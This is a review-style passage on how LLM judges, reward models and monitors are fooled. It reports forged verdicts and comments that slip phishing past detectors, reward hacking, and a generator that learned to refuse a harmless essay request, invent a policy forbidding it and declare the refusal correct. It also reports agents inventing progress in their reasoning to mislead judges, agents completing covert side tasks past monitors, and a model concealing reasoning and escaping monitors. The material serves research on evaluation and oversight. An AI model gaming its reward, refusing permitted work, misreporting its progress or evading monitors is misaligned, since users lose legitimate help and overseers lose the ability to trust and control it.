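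Some of the same forgeries did work against Jev on phishing emails. Of the emails Jev had flagged, one kind of forged verdict got 19% through, another got 24%, and the two together got 29%. Additions that only claimed authority, without giving a verdict on the email, succeeded 3% to 5% of the time. Jev was about as vulnerable as the GPT models. The GLM models were much less vulnerable, and they had also caught more phishing before the forgeries were added. Under the combined forgeries, the GLM models would still flag about 69 to 75 of 100 phishing emails, compared with 43 or 44 for Jev and the GPT models.

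Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that Jev is robust when there is a clear rule to check and weaker when it has to weigh many cues together, as with phishing, but they tested only one task of the second kind. The difference may also be partly due to the questions Jev was given. In moderation, one question Jev answered was whether the message was an attempt to get around safety rules, so a forgery could itself be a reason to block the request. Two forgeries did raise the probability Jev gave this. For emails, Jev only had to choose between "phishing" and "legitimate".

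Llama Guard 3 was the easiest judge to fool. It flagged 52 of the 100 phishing emails, but it missed 62% of those when an added sentence described the email as a training example, leaving only about 20 caught. It never changed its answer when the researchers repeated an unaltered email, so the sentence caused the whole drop. The same sentence had no effect on Jev and got 0% to 28% of flagged emails past the general models. With Prompt Guard 2 it had the opposite effect, raising the share of injections caught from 66% to 100%. Prompt Guard learned from examples of injections, so it may treat any remark about the input as a sign of one. Safety training can therefore make the same sentence more or less effective, depending on what the judge has learned to recognise.

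These attacks were fixed in advance. When a program could keep adjusting the text it added, it got 6 or 7 of 50 phishing emails past Jev and 13 to 20 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra. Most of the program's phrases came from attacks on general models, so the comparison favors Jev. Jev's speed and low price help an attacker, though. In the moderation test, a full search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost $0.05, while the same search against GPT-6 Astra took about 1,600 seconds.

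### Notes to the evaluator

If the restricted format made a judge robust, other typed decision models should resist attacks about equally well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 of them on choosing the better of two answers. Subramanian added a note to the worse answer claiming that someone had verified it, and told every judge to ignore claims about grading.

| Judge | Correct choices that the note reversed |
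|---|---|
| Five decision models, including DReX-Max and Microsoft Decision-1 | 0.0–4.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | 49.0% |
| Seven other decision models | 16.7–40.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 | 0.4–2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, a small general model | 77.3% |

All 14 decision models have the same restricted format, but the note reversed between none and almost half of each model's correct choices. Accuracy without the note did not reliably predict resistance to it either. Mercury-Decide was the most accurate of the 14 on a test of whether answers follow instructions, but it was the most susceptible to the note. The format may still give small models some protection. The note reversed 32.2% of correct choices by Kev 4B, a decision model built from the same base model as Qwen3.5 4B, although the two also differ in their later training.

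Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present, which suggests that it took the note as evidence against the answer. The low rates for the leading general models therefore don't show that they ignored the note. Counting the note against an answer is always right in this test, because the note appears only on the worse answer, but elsewhere it would penalize good work whose author had honestly mentioned a check.

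Splitting the verdict into a checklist of yes-or-no questions reduced the note's success rate from 23.3% to 4.9% for Jev and from 49.0% to 19.8% for Mercury-Decide. But the checklist made DReX-Max more vulnerable to a fake system message, which reversed 5.1% of its correct verdicts without the checklist and 21.7% with it.

The leading models were much easier to sway with text that didn't openly address the judge. In a further test, adding a fake book or web reference to the worse answer changed 27% to 33% of verdicts by Haiku, Opus and GPT-5.6. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed 58% to 91%. Two models checked whether the rewrites kept the content, and excluding the rewrites that failed barely changed the results. A cheerful rewrite of the worse answer changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, so random variation can't explain the effect either.

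An author can't easily use tone to get weak work approved, since the large effect comes from changing the tone of the better answer. Preferring a calm answer is also sometimes reasonable, because an angry one may be less useful. The fake references are more worrying, because an author can add them to weak work and a judge that can't look them up won't know they are false.

### Comments that add no facts

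Models often base decisions on text from several people. A model deciding whether to escalate a support ticket may also read outsiders' comments on it. A comment that adds a relevant fact should sometimes change the decision, so a changed decision doesn't prove manipulation. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) found that this problem undermines earlier results. An existing attack changed 57% of Jev's correct decisions, but it had added new facts in 99 of its 125 successes.

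One attack on the decision model Jev adds comments that only reinterpret what the record already contains, and a separate model rejects any comment that introduces a new fact. The attack reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and 47% to 67% of those made by five other decision models, while repeating the question without comments changed 1.4% of Jev's. An independent check confirmed that most of the successful attacks on Jev had added no facts. Counting only those, the attack reversed 60% of Jev's correct answers to questions about long stories, but 18% of its correct answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages. This supports the idea that Jev is most vulnerable when it has to make an overall judgment. The attacker could see Jev's probabilities and try many times, so a single comment from someone without that access would usually have less effect.

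A restricted output therefore limits what a hijacked judge can do but doesn't protect its verdict. Judging doesn't necessarily make a model robust either. As a web agent, GPT-6 Astra rarely obeyed the injections it recognised, but as a judge it passed a third of the phishing emails it had originally flagged once they contained forged verdicts. The attacks and measures differ too much to show which role is safer, and none of the studies of these judges gave the same text to a model acting as a generator.

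Warning the judge helped only partly. Wang, Chi and Jiang told Jev that the comments were unverified opinions and must not affect its answer. The warning stopped 55% of the attacks that had previously worked, but when they ran the attack again with the warning in place, it still succeeded on 14 of 59 items, compared with 20 before.

The stronger defence is to ask the model again without the outside comments and use that answer. Outsiders then can't influence the decision, however persuasive they are, and this takes at most one extra query. But it also excludes comments that point out a real mistake, unless a trusted reviewer passes them on. It can't protect an AI reviewer from instructions inside a manuscript or a phishing detector from claims inside an email, because in those cases the model has to judge the untrusted text itself.

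## Reward models under training pressure

Outsiders who attack a judge have to guess what will fool it, and they usually get only a few attempts. A generator in training can get more than a million, because a judge called a reward model scores every output. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the generator can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes without anyone intending to deceive it. In several experiments from 2022 to 2026, judges that were accurate on ordinary tests became unreliable as training went on. More capable judges held up better, and the most encouraging results come from a system that kept retraining its judge on the generator's newest outputs.

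### How a reward model turns preferences into training

A reward model starts with comparisons. People, or sometimes other models, read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. The developer then takes a language model, changes it to output a single number instead of text, and adjusts its weights until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers. The usual way to connect the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write in this form:

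P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/s))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards of the two responses, and s describes how noisy the choices are. If s is 1, a response should win 73% of comparisons when its reward is one point higher and 88% when it is two points higher.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, which leaves the generator unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers often limit how far the generator can move from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is zero when two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their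 probabilities move apart.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead. It may compare each response with a reference answer or check it against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. With a rubric, the reward is typically the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met.

### When a reward model favors agreement

An early study showed how a generator can learn the weaknesses of the reward model used to train it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception. The reward model rated a convincing response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually rated the correction higher, but on the hardest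 misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic response 45% of the time. People who could not look anything up also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because another reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure may also partly reflect a preference for fuller responses over bare ones.

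Sharma and colleagues then used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 4,096 responses from a generator told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, so in roughly half of these cases the reward model chose a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 responses from an ordinary generator reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, while reinforcement learning increased two. The generator was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the generator's highest-scoring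 responses, which could explain such mixed results. A reward model that prefers the truth on average can therefore make a generator more sycophantic.

More recent evidence suggests that human preferences are less to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large datasets of human choices. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues also analysed, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered choices from people in five countries.

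Agreement was often appropriate in these data because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3 points. A reward model trained on cases where the user was right may also learn to reward agreement itself.

A model judge's instructions can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with grading rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

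Current reward models still favor users' wrong answers fairly often. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each had ranked the right answer first. They added a user's suggestion to the prompt and recorded how often the model favored it.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
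| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

DeBERTa followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so it seems that it could no longer recognise the right answer once it was given a suggestion. The newer models did much better, but even the most resistant one followed wrong suggestions on nearly a quarter of the questions it could otherwise judge correctly.

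Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases by deleting the direction corresponding to each bias from the reward model's internal state. This reduced biases involving length, position and expressions of uncertainty. It did not work for sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Earlier fixes had sometimes gone too far. Several newer models trained not to favor long responses preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones.

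### Why a low error rate is not enough

Repeated attempts raise the chance that a bad answer gets past a judge, even one that wrongly passes only 1% of bad answers. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 64 bad answers is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%.

How much this matters depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose the judge passes every right answer and about 1% of wrong ones, and the developer picks a passing answer at random. If the generator is right half of the time, 64 attempts will contain about 32 right answers and 0.3 wrongly passed ones, so about 1% of passing answers will be wrong. If the generator is right 1% of the time, 64 attempts will contain about 0.64 right answers and 0.63 wrongly passed ones, so about half of passing answers will be wrong. The same judge is therefore far less useful on hard problems, which are often the ones for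 which developers generate many attempts.

A judge's errors tend to cluster around particular kinds of bad answer, which reinforcement learning can exploit. When the judge accepts one such answer, training makes similar answers more likely. The judge's error rate on the generator's outputs then rises, even though the judge hasn't changed. A fixed test misses this because it uses outputs that weren't optimised against the judge.

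### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, then optimised a generator against the smaller ones. As optimisation went on, the true score rose at first and later fell, even while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Two formulas fit the true score well:

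Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score over the original generator. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised generator. The coefficient α reflects how quickly true quality improves, and β reflects how strongly the losses build up. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

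For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The next table uses invented values, with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this example. Most of the gain comes from the first few responses, and choosing from 60,000 gives a lower true score than choosing from 16. Under the second formula, the true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

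Gao and colleagues give two main reasons for this pattern. The first is noise in the reward. If a reward is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring response owes its score partly to quality and partly to luck. When quality and error vary equally, about half of an unusually high score reflects real quality. True quality therefore rises less than the reward does, but under their assumptions the noise can't make it fall.

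Output quality can fall during optimisation because a reward model learns rules that hold for its training examples, and optimisation produces outputs unlike them. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Making short answers longer then helps at first, but eventually the answers become padded while their rewards keep rising.

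Larger reward models and more training data raised true quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the generator directly on preference data.

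Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and studied how much preference data a given amount of optimisation requires. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. More optimisation stops helping once K exceeds roughly log M. More data also has sharply diminishing returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the gain by about 41% if K is large enough.

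### Near-empty answers that pass

Overoptimisation can also end in complete collapse. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a training run in which the generator's responses shrank to a few words that introduced a solution but didn't give one. The judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, kept marking these responses correct even though it had the reference answers. The researchers then gave ten near-empty responses, some just a punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted these responses, alongside their accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test for judges that have a reference answer.

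| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM (7B) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

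The judges' accuracy varied by about three points, but the share of near-empty responses they accepted ranged from 0.1% to 80.6%. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy would not have known about this difference.

The last two judges were both trained from Qwen 2.5 7B, which accepted 12.6% of the near-empty responses. Training on 160,000 graded answers produced Multi-sub RM, which accepted 1.1%. To make Master-RM, the researchers added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as incorrect, which lowered the rate to 0.1%. Agreement with human graders stayed almost the same. Ordinary training in checking answers therefore accounted for most of the drop, although the added examples also lowered the worst rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

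*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* shows that the fix carries over to new responses of a similar kind, since none of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples. But the researchers chose these responses in advance, and a generator trained against Master-RM could find a different weakness.

Changes to the judge's prompt were less dependable. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen 2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen 2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. When the 72B judge saw only the response and the reference answer, without the question, its rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of broader reasoning questions.

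### Training against model judges

In real training it is hard to tell whether a generator has found a judge's weakness, because nobody has a complete list of those weaknesses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by creating a known weakness. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or self-praise. They trained Qwen3 4B with four such features on two kinds of task.

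In six of the eight combinations, the generator learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps, while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This happened sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good responses early in training, probably because rewarding those responses also reinforced the feature. In one case, the generator initially scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Training on medical questions raised its score to 47.4 with no planted bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

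Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' natural weaknesses. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B against either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS 120B. Every 25 steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the rubric criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share of these criteria that all three rejected.

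| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The generator's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving when training ended. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

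A better judge did not fix gaps in the rubric. Even with the strong judge, frontier models grading with the rubric preferred the trained generator, while those grading without it preferred the original. The trained generator's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly listed things a response should include, so adding material raised the score even when some of it was wrong.

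The weak judge's score also didn't show when to stop training, because it was still at or near its highest at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful signal by taking responses the generator wrote when it could see the rubric and measuring how likely it was to write them without seeing it. This likelihood had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the three frontier models' scores and peaked at about the same time.

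Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning before scoring improves a judge. They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate GPT-OSS 120B, whose scores they treated as true quality. They then trained generators against the small judges and had GPT-OSS 120B score the results. The agreement figures are on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

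| Small judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS 120B | Generator's final score from GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Poor |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on GPT-OSS's reasoning | 86.0 | Poor |
| 4B, trained on GPT-OSS's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, trained on GPT-OSS's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement did not predict which judges would produce high-scoring generators. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement of the five but still produced one.

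But the high scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B generator trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The generator refused the request, invented a policy that forbade it, and added a note declaring the refusal correct. This is a form of prompt injection that the generator developed in training, without a person writing it. In one example, the generator refused to write an essay on habits that lead to success.

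This trick still worked on GPT-OSS 120B after the researchers rewrote the judge's prompt to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the generator scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. This correlated failure is serious because a developer who checked the generator with a larger judge, and then with a second model on a different benchmark, would have seen only good results, although reading a few responses would have exposed the problem. Both judges are OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have.

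Another remedy makes the judge harder for the generator to learn. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly hides part of the rubric at each training step, so the generator never optimises against the same criteria for long. Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best and raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on medical questions and 7% on research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, which would suit the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

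### Retraining the judge alongside the generator

Another option is to update the judge as the generator changes. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests this should help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final true score should be βd log k higher than with a single reward model. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage. The gain comes from correcting errors on unfamiliar outputs, while ordinary noise in the reward remains.

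The best example is a system for writing mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The closer its score was to the expert's, the higher its reward. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw, so they trained a second judge, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. After they added the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

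Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. At first, when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call its proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore based 24% of the generator's reward on the quality of this self-assessment, so that it benefited from admitting mistakes.

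As the generator improved, it wrote proofs that were harder for the verifier to check, and the researchers used these to train the verifier further. To label the proofs, they ran the verifier many times on each one and used the meta-verifier to confirm any reported flaws. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier. For each hard problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times and kept revising the best. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and when the system did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong.

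This use of repeated checks reverses the earlier calculation. If a verifier misses a flaw 90% of the time, independently on each check, the chance that it misses the flaw in all 64 checks is about 0.1%. Repeated checking can therefore make a weak verifier very strict, but it won't catch a flaw that the verifier never notices.

Training a model to judge can also improve it as a generator. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to verify their own mathematical solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better.

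This approach suits proofs well because a reported flaw is either real or not, and confirming it is easier than finding it. A meta-verifier would have less evidence for judging whether an essay is persuasive or advice is kind. Automatic labeling gives a proof full marks when no check finds a genuine flaw, so if every copy of the verifier missed a flaw, the proof would become a training example that teaches the next verifier to accept it. Shao and colleagues' spot checks found that the labels agreed well with experts, which suggests that such misses were rare in their system.

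## Using one model to monitor another

A user asked a web agent to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the run from the agent's actions, screenshots and written reasoning, and correctly called it a failure. Researchers then rewrote the reasoning to say that the agent had selected March 30. They left the click and screenshots unchanged, but Gemini now called the run a success.

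The example comes from *Gaming the Judge*, a study of how far judges trust an agent's account of its own work. This problem arises whenever a monitor decides whether to block an agent's action or send it to a person for review. An agent's reasoning can help a monitor detect misconduct, but it can also mislead it with false claims. Models are also especially likely to accept their own errors, so a monitor's average accuracy can overstate the protection it gives.

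### Changing only the agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* used 800 runs in which web agents attempted tasks such as booking and shopping. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's reasoning at every step but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine models then judged whether each run had succeeded. Since the rewriting couldn't turn a failed run into a successful one, a reliable judge would have kept its verdict.

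Judges were misled most when the agent made up progress in its reasoning. GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V then accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed runs, and o4-mini accepted 7.5 points more. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 7.8 points more when the agent blamed the website for problems, and the increase was about the same when the agent made up progress. The table shows results for four of the judges, with and without a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly.

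| Judge | Failed runs accepted, original reasoning | Increase with invented progress | Same increase when the prompt included a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral 12B | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

The judges that were already the most lenient also had the largest increases. GPT-4o went from accepting fewer than a third of failed runs to accepting more than half. The increase for o4-mini was small in absolute terms, but the number of failed runs it accepted more than doubled.

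Reasoning that only sounded more confident, without inventing anything, added 5 to 10 points. The study also tested tone in live runs with two agents built on GPT-5 mini. One had instructions to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. They completed nearly the same share of 50 tasks, but GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 points.

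Difficulty reading screenshots explains only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's acceptance of failed runs by 17.5 points. Having the judge reason for longer and taking a majority vote across several verdicts also reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

The judges that best resisted the rewritten reasoning also rejected the most runs that had really succeeded, and the stronger defences lowered acceptance of successful runs by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that the defences mainly made judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress. Kim and Khashabi's judges similarly resisted bad counterarguments but also rejected good ones.

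### How reasoning helps a monitor

The simplest defence is to hide the agent's reasoning from the monitor. *Gaming the Judge* tested this on runs whose reasoning had not been altered. Hiding the reasoning reduced the share of successful runs that judges accepted, by up to 13 points for o4-mini, and the runs they did accept were not much more likely to be real successes. A list of clicks can be hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

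METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a larger benefit in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Each agent had a main task, such as a software exercise, and a side task that it was supposed to complete without alerting a monitor. The side tasks ranged from counting items in a list to installing software with a known security flaw. The monitor, which was told only about the main task, read a record of the run and estimated the probability that the agent had done something else. For each pairing of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that 5% of runs in which the agent did only the main task would trigger an alarm.

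When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without access to its reasoning and 80% of the time with access. The false-positive rate stayed at 5%, so the monitors weren't simply flagging all runs more readily.

Seeing the agent's reasoning helped monitors much less when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of its reasoning, which may have left out useful details. Monitors also caught this agent very often without the summaries, so there was less room to improve. The test was small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR hadn't tried to get the best performance out of either agents or monitors. The results are strong evidence that GPT-5's reasoning was informative in this setting, but weaker evidence about an agent determined to mislead its monitor.

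The two studies are compatible because METR gave monitors the reasoning that GPT-5 actually produced, while *Gaming the Judge* replaced an agent's reasoning with claims designed to make failure look like success. How much a monitor should rely on an agent's reasoning depends on which of these two cases the agent more closely resembles.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a mathematical account of this trade-off. Suppose a monitor tries to predict a property Y of an agent's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. X is the prompt and Z is the agent's reasoning, often called its chain of thought. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then:

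0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

The term I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y beyond what the prompt reveals. It is never negative, because an ideal monitor can ignore reasoning that doesn't help, and it is zero when the reasoning reveals nothing new about Y.

Real monitors can do worse, and Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall to two kinds of error. An information gap arises when the monitor can't tell from the reasoning what the agent will do. An elicitation error arises when the monitor misjudges the output even if it knows what it is. They expect elicitation errors, such as those that occur when misleading rationalisations distract the monitor, to be the larger problem for current models.

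Their model also helps explain when reasoning is useful to a monitor that can already see the agent's actions. In the model, the property depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that saw both would learn nothing more from the reasoning. But a real monitor may struggle to work out what a long series of commands achieves, and it can learn this from the reasoning. The reasoning also comes before the action, so the monitor may have time to stop the action.

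### Reasoning is becoming less informative

This benefit is shrinking in some of the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and treats monitoring as a backup to the model's own good behavior.

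The decline may be because more capable models can do more work without writing it down. Another possible reason is a looped design, which runs text through the same layers several times and which some observers suspect Astra uses. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the second idea on small open models. They doubled one model's loops from four to eight and asked it to conceal what its answers relied on. A score for how well its reasoning revealed this fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions. However, scores changed little on five of the eight tasks, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. These results are weak evidence about Astra because the models tested were small.

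*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be readable, and it must reflect how the model actually reaches its output. The monitor must catch harmful behavior, and it must do this better with the reasoning than with the actions alone. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish evidence on some of these conditions, but none covers all five, and they use different methods, which makes comparison difficult.

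The last condition is the most useful to a developer choosing what to show a monitor. Comparing the monitor's performance when it sees only actions, only reasoning, or both would show whether the benefit METR found still holds for a new model. Davies and Bearman recommend including a scenario in which the agent's reasoning is biased, which would also measure the harm found in *Gaming the Judge*.

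### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor can't help if the monitor would have made the same mistake anyway. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six open models that answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged answers in a fresh context, without the reference answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

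A high acceptance rate could simply mean that the models were lenient. To test this, Jin and colleagues had every model judge the wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six judges still favored their own errors.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of acceptance are the probability that a judge accepts an answer divided by the probability that the judge rejects it. An odds ratio of 2 means these odds are twice as high for the judge's own wrong answers as for other models' wrong answers. The last column is an illustration that assumes each judge accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers.

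| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | Own errors accepted if it accepts 60% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 | 78% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 | 83% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | 89% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | 93% |

For MedGemma, switching to an equally strict judge without this bias would raise the share of errors caught in this illustration from 7% to 40%.

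A general preference for their own writing explains part of the effect, but the models also seem to be especially lenient toward their own errors. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they accepted their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers. The size of this extra leniency is uncertain, and much of it came from Gemma.

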